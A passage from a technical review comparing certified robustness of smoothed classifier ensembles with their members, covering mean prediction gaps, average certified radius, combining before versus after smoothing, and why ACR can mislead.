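|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs where the ensemble is below its worst member | 3.9% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| Inputs where it is above its best member | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Mean gap of the per-input best | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Mean gap of the ensemble | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Mean gap of the plotted member | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
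| Mean gap of the per-input worst | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Inputs where the ensemble is above the plotted member | 35.5% | 43.7% | 47.6% | 43.2% |

The gaps shrink as the noise level σ grows, but the certified radii do not. For these smoothed networks, the certified radius is about 0.63σ times the gap, so the plotted CIFAR-10 member's mean radius rises from 0.12 to 0.19 to 0.29 across the three noise levels even though its mean gap falls from 0.76 to 0.46. Petrov and colleagues warn that a smoother classifier tends to have smaller gaps. Gaps are a fair way to compare an ensemble with its own members, but not to compare noise levels.

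The ensembles' radii differ very little from those of the plotted members. The ensemble's mean radius is smaller by about 0.005 and 0.006 at the two lower noise levels on CIFAR-10, and by about 0.013 on ImageNet. A Euclidean change of 0.013 is enough to alter one pixel by about three brightness steps out of 255.

### How often the ensemble is worse

Whether an ensemble usually loses depends on what one compares it with.

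An ensemble almost never has a larger gap than the best of its members at the same input. On CIFAR-10, no ensemble did on any of the 1,000 images, and on ImageNet the ensemble did on 7 of 500. This comparison is demanding because it picks the best of several networks after the fact, separately for each image. As the earlier example showed, even an ensemble that answers with its most robust member at each input does not necessarily have that member's radius.

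The result is much closer when the ensemble is compared with one member fixed in advance. The ensemble had the larger gap on between 35.5 and 47.6 per cent of inputs. Petrov and colleagues conclude that the ensembles have smaller certificates than individual classifiers on more than half of all inputs, but the remaining inputs include any ties as well as losses. Ties are possible where every member gives nearly all its votes to the same class. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the ensemble had the larger gap on 476 images, so 24 ties among the other 524 would reduce the losses to exactly half.

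The ensemble was less robust than every one of its members on 3.3 to 4.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 10.2 per cent of ImageNet images. Such inputs were far rarer than in the simulation, but in all four ensembles they were more common than inputs where the ensemble was more robust than its best member.

For the same measurements, "less robust than its members" could therefore describe an ensemble on nearly every input or on about one in 30, depending on the comparison. The comparison with a fixed member is the relevant one for someone choosing between the ensemble and a single network, and there the ensembles were only slightly less robust.

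Disagreement about the top class probably helps explain why the ImageNet ensemble fell outside the range of its members so much more often, in both directions, since disagreement is easier with 1,000 classes to choose from. The ImageNet members' gaps spanned a wider range at each input, 0.27 on average, than those of the six CIFAR-10 networks at the same noise level, which spanned 0.20. This was despite the ImageNet ensemble having only three members. Three numbers usually span a narrower range than six from the same source, which makes it easier for an average to fall outside. The dataset, the network and the number of members all changed together, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

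Petrov and colleagues note that the seven ImageNet gains were far below the theoretical ceiling. That comparison is less informative than it seems, because with 1,000 classes an ensemble needs 999 members, each with a different runner-up class, to reach the ceiling. If the best member's gap is 0.5, the ceiling is about 0.75, but three equally weighted members that share a top class can't exceed 0.67. The absence of any gains on CIFAR-10 is better evidence that gains are rare for networks of this kind.

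### Why there was no average win

These ensembles could have beaten the plotted member on average, because the per-input best had a higher mean gap than that member, by 0.13, 0.14 and 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.14 on ImageNet. But the ensembles fell short of the per-input best by 0.16, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.16, respectively. Three of them therefore had a lower mean gap than the plotted member, by 0.02 or 0.03, and the CIFAR-10 ensemble at σ = 1.0 tied with it after rounding.

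The per-input best's lead of 0.13 was partly an effect of taking a maximum. Even if six networks were equally good and their gaps varied at random, the largest gap would be well above a typical one. The largest gap may also belong to a network that is confidently wrong. The lead is therefore weak evidence that the networks had different strengths that an ensemble could combine.

Disagreement about the top class probably caused the ensemble's deficit, but the inputs where its gap was below every member's can't easily account for all of it. On the horse-or-deer image, the ensemble's gap was about 0.18 below the mean of its members' gaps. If that was typical of such inputs, which made up 3.9 per cent of all inputs at σ = 0.25, they lowered the ensemble's mean gap by only 0.007. That is about a quarter of the 0.03 by which the ensemble trailed the plotted member.

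The rest may come from milder disagreements. Suppose five members predict "horse" with a gap of 0.8, one predicts "deer" with a gap of 0.2, and no other class gets any votes. The ensemble's gap is 0.63, which is 0.07 below the members' average of 0.70 but still far above the worst member's gap, so this input would not appear in the first row of the table. Many small losses of this kind could outweigh the gains from members with different runners-up.

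Petrov and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the averages. They write that someone who cares about robustness would do better to choose an individual classifier in all four cases, and that real ensembles seem to worsen robustness across distributions of inputs. The differences are in that direction in three of the four cases, but they are too small to justify much concern about using such an ensemble, especially if it is more accurate.

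### Near-ties

The worst outcome for an ensemble is to have a gap of almost zero on an input where every member's gap is comfortably larger. All four ensembles had such inputs. Petrov and colleagues don't report how many, but the ensemble's gap on these inputs is smaller than the worst member's, so their share can't exceed the figure in the first row of the table.

The six networks that split between "horse" and "deer" on the CIFAR-10 image belong to the ensemble with σ = 1.0. The smallest gap of any member is 0.09, which certifies a radius of about 0.056, while the ensemble's gap of 0.0069 certifies only 0.0043, about a thirteenth as much. The latter radius is roughly the distance an image moves when one pixel changes by a single brightness step.

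The drop was even larger for the overskirt photograph that three ImageNet networks put in three different wrong classes. The ensemble's gap was 0.0076, so its certified radius was almost 30 times smaller than the least robust member's.

Petrov and colleagues suggest that this fragility might be a sign of better calibration, meaning that the ensemble's confidence better matches its chance of being right. The overskirt supports this reading well, because three confident predictions were all wrong, and a user who saw a near-tie would at least know not to rely on the result. A system could send such images to a person.

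The horse-or-deer case is less clear-cut. If the animal was a horse, the networks that chose "horse" were right and had some protection against an attacker, which the ensemble lost by averaging them with the others. The ensemble's uncertainty may accurately reflect the networks' disagreement, but an attacker can still exploit it. Petrov and colleagues also did not test the suggestion, which would require checking whether the ensemble makes more errors on inputs with small gaps than on inputs with large ones, or whether people disagree about the same images.

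### Wrong predictions with large gaps

Every row of the table counts confident mistakes as robust, which could affect a large share of the inputs. Horváth and colleagues trained their networks with two main recipes, and Petrov and colleagues don't name the one behind the networks they used. With either recipe, a single network of the same type misclassified many of Horváth and colleagues' test images or could not classify them with enough statistical confidence:

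| | Wrong or undecided |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 23–28% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 35–37% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 52–56% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 57–59% |

At the highest noise level, more than half of the gaps in the averages may therefore come from predictions not worth protecting.

If wrong predictions counted as zero, an averaging ensemble could never score below its worst member, so all four percentages in the first row of the main table would be zero. The mean gaps would fall for both the members and the ensemble, but not necessarily by the same amount, because averaging can correct some mistakes and introduce others. The published gaps aren't enough to determine which classifier would then have the higher average.

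### Random seeds and sampling error

Four ensembles are a small sample, and all combine networks that differ only in their seed. They are weak evidence about members with different architectures, or about members trained to have different runners-up, the case where the theory predicts gains. Petrov and colleagues also used only equal weights. Unequal weights probably wouldn't help much for networks of nearly equal quality, but they could matter for a more varied ensemble.

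Only one member is plotted, so the comparison could be distorted if that member is unusually robust or fragile. Results from Horváth and colleagues suggest that this risk is small here. They measured the average certified radius (ACR) of 50 ResNet20s that differed only by seed, at σ = 0.25. With the simpler of their two recipes, the ACR had a mean of 0.435 and a standard deviation of 0.005, about 1 per cent of the mean. If mean gaps vary by the same proportion, they differ by about 0.008 among networks like the plotted member, well below the ensemble's deficit of 0.03. This is only a rough guide, because the ACR counts mistakes as zero and uses a different radius formula.

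Other kinds of certificate can vary far more between seeds. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only by seed and whose accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. For each network, they ran a program that searches for a proof of robustness on 100 images. When no pixel could change by more than 0.007, the program found proofs for an average of 54.3 per cent of images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks.

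Part of this spread comes from measuring at a single threshold. The average share of images with a proof fell from 81.6 per cent at a threshold of 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008, so a 29-point gap corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in radius. That is still about 14 per cent of the radius, far more than the 1 per cent among the smoothed networks. Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training without added noise, which may explain some of the contrast. Outside randomized smoothing, then, one seed may not represent the others.

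It also complicates the advice to use a single member. Following that advice means choosing a member, and Le and Cao found that a choice made on one set of images doesn't always hold up on another. They split each set of 100 images in half and compared how many proofs each network had in the two halves. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97 at every limit they tested, but on photographs of the surface of Mars it fell as low as 0.31.

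The limited number of test images adds ordinary sampling error. Treating the images as random draws gives these approximate 95 per cent ranges for the share of inputs where the ensemble is below its worst member:

- CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25: 2.9 to 5.3 per cent
- CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5: 3.0 to 5.5 per cent
- CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0: 2.4 to 4.6 per cent
- ImageNet, σ = 1.0: 7.8 to 13.2 per cent

The three CIFAR-10 rates are too close to show any effect of the noise level, while the ImageNet rate is clearly higher. An ensemble with no gains over its best member among 1,000 images may still have gains on other inputs. If gains occurred on 0.3 per cent of inputs, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5 per cent of the time. The three CIFAR-10 ensembles share the same images, so their results aren't 3,000 independent trials. On ImageNet, 7 gains in 500 images are compatible with a true rate between about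 0.7 and 2.9 per cent.

Sampling error also matters for the comparison with the plotted member. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble had the larger gap on 47.6 per cent of images, with a range of about 44.5 to 50.7 per cent, which includes one half. The mean gaps both round to 0.46, so the unrounded means could differ by up to 0.01 in either direction. Petrov and colleagues say the ensemble's average was smaller in all four cases, but the published figures show no difference in this one.

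### Later studies

As of December 2026, no replication of these experiments appears to have been published, nor any similar input-by-input comparison from 2025 or 2026. A larger comparison on CIFAR-10 would not take much computation. Horváth and colleagues trained 50 ResNet20s for each noise level and recipe, enough for eight separate ensembles of six, and certifying one network on 500 images took them about 50 minutes on a single graphics card. An ensemble that averages smoothed members can reuse the members' results, so it requires almost no further computation.

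Recent work on certified ensembles instead reports totals over a test set. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of how a smoothed majority vote can have a larger certified radius, but it measures robustness by an overall certified error. Sadig and colleagues report certified accuracy at a series of radii. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.75, a single smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 87 per cent, and their ensemble based on the geometric median had 93 per cent. The ensemble could have reached that total by keeping every certificate the single network had and adding 6 per cent of the images, or by losing 7 per cent and adding 13.

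## Benchmark studies that find ensembles more robust

Petrov and colleagues found that averaging slightly lowered the mean prediction gap of networks trained by Horváth and colleagues, who had reported the opposite. Horváth and colleagues' ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius (ACR) 5 to 21 per cent higher than that of their strongest member. The two groups smoothed at different points in the calculation and measured robustness differently.

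### Ensembles against their strongest member

For each noisy copy of an image, Horváth and colleagues averaged the members' logits, the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities, and took the class with the highest average as the ensemble's answer. They then applied randomized smoothing to these answers as if they came from a single network.

They chose a strong single network for comparison. On CIFAR-10, they ranked the members on 500 separate images and reported the best one's results. On ImageNet, they picked the member that did best on the test images themselves, which favours the single network. The table gives ACR for three training methods. "Noise" adds Gaussian noise to the training images. "Consistency" also rewards a network for making similar predictions on different noisy copies of the same image, and "SmoothAdv" trains on images altered by an attack.

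| | Members | Strongest member | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5, noise | 10 | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5, consistency | 10 | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0, noise | 3 | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0, consistency | 3 | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0, SmoothAdv | 3 | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% |

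One gain is below the 5 to 21 per cent range given in the paper's abstract. The simplest recipe gained the most on both datasets, which fits the idea that ensembling helps less when the members are already robust.

The gains also varied with radius. For the noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks, ensembling raised certified accuracy from 65.8 to 69.0 per cent at radius 0 and from 22.0 to 29.8 per cent at radius 1. The SmoothAdv ensemble was slightly worse than its strongest member at radius 0 (52.4 against 52.6 per cent) but better at radius 1.5 (30.4 against 28.0 per cent).

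Petrov and colleagues used ensembles of six ResNet20s, and Horváth and colleagues had measured ensembles of five and of fifty such networks:

| ACR of ResNet20s on CIFAR-10 | One | Five | Fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, noise | 0.434 | 0.500 | 0.517 |
| σ = 0.25, consistency | 0.528 | 0.547 | 0.551 |
| σ = 0.5, noise | 0.534 | 0.615 | 0.630 |
| σ = 0.5, consistency | 0.691 | 0.723 | 0.729 |

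Five networks provide most of the gain, which is about 15 per cent with noise training and 4 or 5 per cent with consistency training. So the small ensembles in the later study were large enough to show an effect.

Extra computation does not fully explain the ensembles' advantage. An ensemble of three noise-trained ResNet20s had a higher average certified radius (ACR) than one ResNet110, which belongs to the same family and has more than twice as many weights as the three combined. Giving a single network more noisy copies of each input, to match the ensemble's computation, helped only marginally at most radii.

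### Why averaging steadies the answers

Horváth and colleagues' explanation concerns how much a network's answers vary under noise. For one image and one rival class, let z be the logit of the most common class minus the logit of the rival. This margin varies between noisy copies of the image. The network predicts the most common class on every copy where z is positive, so the share of such copies is the pA in the smoothing formula.

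Suppose each of k members has a margin with mean m and variance s², and any two members' margins have correlation ζ. The average of the margins still has mean m. Its variance combines k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of ζs², all divided by k²:

variance of the average = s² × (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

Ten uncorrelated members reduce the variance to a tenth of its original value. With ζ = 0.5, ten members reduce it only to 0.55 of the original value, and adding more can never reduce it below ζ times the original value.

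When the mean is positive, a narrower spread leaves fewer copies with a negative margin, so pA rises. If the margin follows a normal distribution and there is only one rival, then pA = Φ(m/s), and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) is simply σm/s. The radius is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so the ensemble multiplies it by

√( k / (1 + ζ(k − 1)) ).

An ensemble of ten members with ζ = 0.5 has a radius 1.35 times as large as a single member's. Horváth and colleagues also show, without assuming a normal distribution, that pA is at least 1 minus the sum, over all rival classes, of the margin's variance divided by its squared mean.

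The normal model, fitted to as many as 50 ResNet20s, predicted that going from one network to 50 would increase the expected certified radius for one sample image by 191 per cent. Drawing 50 times as many noisy copies for a single network would increase it by only 28 per cent, because extra copies make the estimate of pA more precise without changing pA itself.

The argument has two limits. First, if the mean margin favours a wrong class, averaging makes the ensemble more consistently wrong. Second, the variance in the model includes differences between training runs, which are fixed once the networks are trained. At a given input, each trained member has its own mean margin, and the ensemble's is their average. Steadier answers therefore don't guarantee that the ensemble has a larger radius than its best member at every input. With ten members and ζ = 0.5 under noise, it does only if that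 member's mean margin is less than 1.35 times the average.

### Training members to differ

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, also combined their members before smoothing, but they called the gains from ordinary ensembles marginal. They obtained larger gains by training three networks together. These are their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5:

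| Basic training recipe | Single network | Ordinary ensemble | Ensemble with diversity training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 13.6% | 15.9% | 24.9% |
| SmoothAdv | 21.9% | 24.2% | 30.3% |

Their results for ordinary ensembles are closer to those of Horváth and colleagues than the word "marginal" suggests. The rise from 13.6 to 15.9 per cent is 2.3 percentage points, or 17 per cent of the starting value. Horváth and colleagues usually reported gains in the second way, as percentages of the single network's score, and their CIFAR-10 ensembles had ten members rather than three.

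The diversity training follows from a condition on gradients. Let the lead be the correct class's averaged score minus a rival's, and let β limit how fast each member's gradients can change from place to place. Yang and colleagues prove that the ensemble is robust at radius r if, for every rival,

length of the lead's gradient ≤ lead / r − βr.

If β is zero, the scores are linear and the condition is that r is at most the lead divided by its slope, which is the distance to the decision boundary. Averaging can reduce this slope. Two gradients of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71, so if the lead stays the same, the distance grows by 41 per cent.

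The training adds two penalties for each pair of members that classify a noisy training image correctly. One grows as the two members' leads over their runner-up classes shrink. The other is the length of the sum of the gradients of those leads, which is small when the gradients are short or point in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues found that both penalties helped and that the gradient penalty mattered more at large radii.

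Their theorem can't guarantee robustness at radius 1.5, however. For smoothed scores they prove the condition with β = 2/σ², which makes the right-hand side negative for any r above 0.71σ, and their largest noise level σ was 1.0. The certified accuracies in the table come from ordinary randomized smoothing instead. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition becomes coarse at large radii but note that the training still works well there.

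On ImageNet with the noise recipe, diversity training lowered the ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images from 58.2 to 52.2 per cent while raising its certified accuracy at radius 3 from 14.4 to 18.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, it did not lower accuracy on unaltered images.

The increase from 24.2 to 30.3 per cent is the difference between two ensembles. The penalties also encourage each member to have a larger lead of its own, so part of the increase may come from better members rather than from combining them. The main tables don't show how large that part is, because they leave out the scores of the diversity-trained members. Training method can matter as much as ordinary averaging, since a single network trained with MACER, the method of Zhai and colleagues, had a certified accuracy of 23.4 per cent at the same radius.

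Yang and colleagues also tried classifying each noisy copy of an input with the member that had the largest margin on that copy. With SmoothAdv and diversity training, this and averaging both scored 30.4 per cent. The certificate for this method is sound because smoothing treats the members and the switching rule together as one base classifier, whereas switching members made the certificates of cascades unsound.

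*Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) extended the variance argument to ensembles whose members have different training recipes, and warned that such an ensemble may do harm if its members' margins vary together too strongly. Suppose two members have the same mean margin, standard deviations of 1 and 3, and a correlation of 0.9. Their average has a standard deviation of 1.96, so under the normal model the ensemble's radius is about half the steadier member's, though still larger than the other member's. Liu and colleagues therefore propose choosing the weights separately for each input.

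### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies report further gains, but mostly over something other than the ensemble's own members. Sadig and colleagues trained five networks with different amounts of noise, each learning from the softened predictions of a teacher network. They compared the ensemble with a separate single network and with SWEEN, an earlier method for weighting the members of a smoothed ensemble. On CIFAR-10 they reported these certified accuracies:

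| | Single network | SWEEN | Weighted ensemble of Sadig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, radius 0 | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| σ = 0.25, radius 0.75 | 22% | 30% | 36% |
| σ = 1.0, radius 1.0 | 11% | 16% | 20% |

The ensemble's advantage appears at large radii, as it did in the earlier studies. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, the same method was worse than the single network at radius 0.5 (87 against 92 per cent) but much better at radius 1.5 (58 against 39 per cent).

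None of these differences isolates the effect of combining networks, because the single network had neither the teacher nor the varied noise. Comparing the ensemble with its members would have taken little extra work, because the method already measures each member's certified accuracy on validation images to set that member's weight.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies a different kind of vote, in which the voters are copies of one trained network with random changes to their weights. The experiments compare this vote with and without a training penalty that limits how much the network's layers amplify their inputs. The penalty modestly increased the certified radius on four datasets, but since both versions are votes, the results don't show whether voting is more robust than using the original network.

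The study also uses another formula for the radius:

R = σ √( −2 ln( 1 − (√pA − √pB)² ) ).

With pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.2, this gives 0.67σ, while the usual formula gives 0.84σ. According to the study, its figures are not comparable with those for ordinary smoothed classifiers.

Only one of these studies makes the direct comparison with the strongest member its main result:

| Study | Main comparison |
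|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues | The ensemble's strongest member |
| Yang and colleagues | Single networks with the same basic recipe, ordinary ensembles and other methods |
| Liu and colleagues | Networks trained by other methods |
| *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy* | The same vote without the training penalty |
| Sadig and colleagues | A separate single network and another ensemble method |

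### Combining before or after smoothing

Horváth and colleagues used the harder baseline, the strongest member, and still found a gain, so the choice of baseline can't explain why they disagree with Petrov and colleagues.

A more promising explanation is the order of operations, since Petrov and colleagues smoothed each member before averaging. Suppose there are two classes and three members, each right on 80 per cent of noisy copies, with independent errors. Averaging the members' smoothed outputs leaves the share at 0.80, for a radius of 0.84σ. If the members vote on each copy instead, the majority is right with probability

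0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Smoothing the vote then gives a radius of 1.26σ, half as large again, from the same three networks.

The difference arises because the ensemble that combines first settles on one class for each copy. Suppose that on one noisy copy of a horse, the members give "horse" scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and "deer" the rest. This copy then contributes to the share for "horse" as follows:

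| Procedure | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Turn each member's scores into a label, then average | 0.67 |
| Average the scores and never turn them into a label | 0.63 |
| Average the scores, then turn the result into a label | 1 |

Petrov and colleagues don't specify whether they smoothed labels or scores. If they smoothed labels, the three-member example applies directly. If they smoothed scores, each member has an average score of 0.80 instead of being right on 80 per cent of copies, and averaging three such members still gives 0.80. Neither version includes the final step that raised the share to 0.896.

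With scores alone, averaging over members and then over copies gives the same result as the reverse. Yang and colleagues rely on this in their theory, which deals with smoothed scores. They treat the version with labels, which their experiments use, as an approximation to the version with scores. In the three-member example, if the members are almost certain of their answer on every copy, the share is about 0.80 with scores and 0.896 with labels, so the approximation omits much of the benefit of voting.

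The theorems about averaging don't cover ensembles that combine their members before smoothing, so the gains don't contradict them. With two classes, an averaging ensemble can't have a larger gap than its best member, but voting before smoothing increased the gap from 0.60 to 0.79.

The radius formula provides stronger evidence that the order matters. Horváth and colleagues computed radii with the two-class form, σΦ⁻¹(pA), under which an ensemble that averages smoothed members cannot have a higher ACR than its best member. On ImageNet, the baseline was the best member on the test images, so smoothing first could not have produced the gains, apart from sampling error. On CIFAR-10, a different member might have done better on the test images than the one they had selected, but this is unlikely to explain the 21 per cent gain.

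Combining first can also produce an ensemble that loses at every input but wins on average. Suppose there are again two classes and three members with independent errors. At each of three equally likely inputs, one member is right on 95 per cent of noisy copies, another on 80 per cent and the third on 60 per cent, and the members rotate through these rates from one input to the next.

| | Mean radius |
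|---|---|
| Best member at each input | 1.64σ |
| Vote on each copy, then smooth | 1.27σ |
| Any single member | 0.91σ |
| Smooth each member, then average | 0.78σ |

At every input, the vote has a smaller radius than the best member for that input, but its average radius across inputs is well above any single member's. The ensemble that smooths first does worse than the best member in both comparisons.

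### Correlated members

Real networks don't make independent errors, and the gain shrinks as their errors become more alike. The next table again starts from three members that are each right on 80 per cent of copies. For the vote, all three members are assumed to give the same answer on a share of the copies equal to the correlation, and to answer independently on the rest. The figures for averaging use the normal model of the margins.

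| Correlation between members | Vote on each copy | Average the margins on each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26σ | 1.46σ |
| 0.25 | 1.14σ | 1.19σ |
| 0.5 | 1.03σ | 1.03σ |
| 0.75 | 0.93σ | 0.92σ |
| 1 | 0.84σ | 0.84σ |

Averaging does better than voting when the members are independent because it accounts for each one's confidence. At a correlation of 0.75, either method increases the radius by only about a tenth. The two columns measure correlation differently, one between right and wrong answers and the other between margins, so the rows aren't exactly equivalent.

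Combining first can make the result worse. If the members' errors always come in pairs, the vote's error rate is 30 per cent and its radius is only 0.52σ, below every member's. If all the members usually choose the wrong class, the vote chooses it even more often. For example, three independent members that are each right on 40 per cent of copies produce a vote that is right on 35 per cent.

### Correct answers and larger radii

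The studies also differ in how they treat mistakes. ACR gives an ensemble credit for correcting its members' errors, but the mean gap used by Petrov and colleagues does not.

Horváth and colleagues' figures show roughly how much this matters, because ACR equals the share of images classified correctly multiplied by the mean radius on those images. Dividing ACR by certified accuracy at radius 0 gives the mean radius. For one and five ResNet20s, the results are:

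| | Correct, one network | Correct, five | Mean radius when correct, one | Mean radius when correct, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, noise | 77.4% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| σ = 0.25, consistency | 71.8% | 73.0% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| σ = 0.5, noise | 65.2% | 67.6% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| σ = 0.5, consistency | 62.6% | 62.2% | 1.10 | 1.16 |

Correcting mistakes is only a small part of why these ensembles did well. With noise training, about a quarter of the gain in ACR comes from more correct answers and the rest from larger radii. This split is approximate because the ensemble and the single network correctly classify slightly different sets of images. In the last row, ACR rose even though accuracy fell slightly.

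How mistakes are scored may explain more of the deficit that Petrov and colleagues found. Suppose there are two classes, two members are right with a gap of 0.5 each, and a third is wrong with a gap of 0.4. Their average is right with a gap of 0.2. The members' mean gap is 0.47 if the wrong member's gap counts as robustness and 0.33 if it counts as zero. Counting it as zero therefore halves the ensemble's deficit at this input, from 0.27 to 0.13.

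### The curved radius formula

The Gaussian radius grows at an increasing rate as pA nears 1, which affects the two kinds of ensemble in opposite ways.

The curve puts an ensemble that smooths first at a disadvantage. Two members with pA of 0.99 and 0.60 have radii of 2.33σ and 0.25σ, for a mean of 1.29σ. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.795 and a radius of 0.82σ. With two classes, the mean gap is 0.59 for both the members and the ensemble, so a study of gaps would find no difference, even though the ensemble's radius is more than a third smaller than the members' mean. If Petrov and colleagues had averaged Gaussian radii computed with the two-class form, their ensembles would probably have looked worse.

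When an ensemble combines its members' predictions first, the curve can enlarge the benefit. If three independent members are each right on 90 per cent of copies, their vote is right on 97.2 per cent. The gap rises by 18 per cent, from 0.80 to 0.94, but the radius rises by 49 per cent, from 1.28σ to 1.91σ. Because the gap has also grown, the formula only makes an existing gain look larger.

With more than two classes, the choice between the two forms of the Gaussian formula also matters. Delattre and colleagues note that the general form is more accurate, especially at high noise levels, where the probabilities spread over more classes. The choice could therefore affect a comparison at σ = 1.0 more than one at σ = 0.25.

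### A test of the three explanations

The two studies differ in whether they smooth or combine first, how they count mistakes, and which radius formula they use. To separate the effects of these differences, one could run the six ResNet20s in each of Petrov and colleagues' ensembles on the same noisy copies of the same images and save the scores. One could then use these scores to evaluate every member and two versions of each ensemble, one that smooths first and one that combines first. For each classifier, one would report the mean gap and the mean Gaussian radius, each calculated once with mistakes counted as robust and once with mistakes counted as zero.

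If the order of combining and smoothing is the main cause, the ensemble that combines first should have a larger mean gap than the best single member even when mistakes count as robust, and the ensemble that smooths first should not. If the treatment of mistakes is the main cause, the ensemble that smooths first should overtake the best member in mean gap once mistakes count as zero. If the formula is the main cause, switching from gaps to radii should change whether the same ensemble is judged more robust than the best member. With the two-class form of the formula, this switch can't favour the ensemble that smooths first.

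At the speed Horváth and colleagues reported, running one ensemble's six networks on 500 images would take about five hours. The same scores could also be used to count the images on which the ensemble that combines first has a smaller radius than the best member for that image. This count can't be computed from total certified accuracy.

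## What a single average hides

The ensembles of Horváth and colleagues gained 3 to 21 per cent in average certified radius (ACR), but the value of that gain depends on whether ACR is a good measure of robustness. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should abandon it. They surveyed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten claimed the best results so far, and seven of those, including the ensemble paper by Horváth and colleagues, relied on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

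### A constant classifier with a large ACR

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "horse" is right on 10 per cent of a test set with ten equally common classes. Every noisy copy of those images gets the same label, so pA is 1 and the formula σΦ⁻¹(pA) gives an infinite radius. The radius is finite in practice only because pA is estimated by sampling. If all N sampled copies get the same label, one can conclude with confidence 1 − α only that pA is at least α^(1/N). With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the radius is 3.81σ, and the ACR is a tenth of that, 0.38σ.

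The proof by Sun and colleagues is the same calculation for K classes. The most common class makes up at least 1/K of the test set, so a classifier that always predicts it has

ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the bound grows without limit. To push the ACR above a target M, N must exceed log α / log Φ(MK/σ). (The paper prints this fraction upside down.)

The constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of noisy copies. With ten classes and σ = 1, reaching an ACR of 1 would take about 10²⁴ copies per image. At the usual 100,000 copies, its ACR is 0.38, still below the 0.53 that Sun and colleagues measured for a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain noise. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the constant classifier's ACR would be 0.004. The theorem therefore doesn't directly undermine published rankings, but it proves that a classifier can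 have a high ACR while failing completely on most classes.

Certified accuracy is only a partial remedy. The constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 10 per cent at every radius up to 3.8, while the noise-trained network falls to 9.2 per cent at radius 1.75. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy because a majority-class predictor must be correct and certified to score high on it, but such a predictor meets both conditions on every input from the majority class. If 80 per cent of network traffic is harmless, labelling everything harmless gives 80 per cent certified accuracy at every radius up to the sampling limit.

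*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) adds a useful measure, the proportion of correct predictions among those with a certificate of at least r. For the constant classifier on ten balanced classes, this proportion is 10 per cent at every radius.

### The number of noisy copies

Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers. One always predicts the same class when there are two equally common classes, and the other is right on 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every input. The last row extends their calculation to the usual number of copies.

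| Copies per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice, although the classifiers stay the same. In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) found that cutting the number of copies by a factor of 10 or 100 commonly shrinks the radius by about 20 per cent. The loss varies with pA. When the number of copies falls from 100,000 to 1,000, the radius shrinks by about 11 per cent at pA = 0.9, but by 35 per cent at pA = 1.

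With consistency training, the ten-network ensemble of Horváth and colleagues had an average certified radius (ACR) 7 per cent higher than its strongest member's. The advantage shrank to half a per cent when they gave that member a million noisy copies of each input, to match the ensemble's computation.

The ensemble was still ahead at every tabulated radius up to 1.75, for example by 59.0 to 54.8 per cent at radius 0.25. Most of the single network's ACR gain came from radii near 2, which 100,000 copies can't certify at σ = 0.5 even if all of them agree. With plain noise training, the extra copies closed much less of the gap (0.552 against 0.648).

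### Easy inputs and hard inputs

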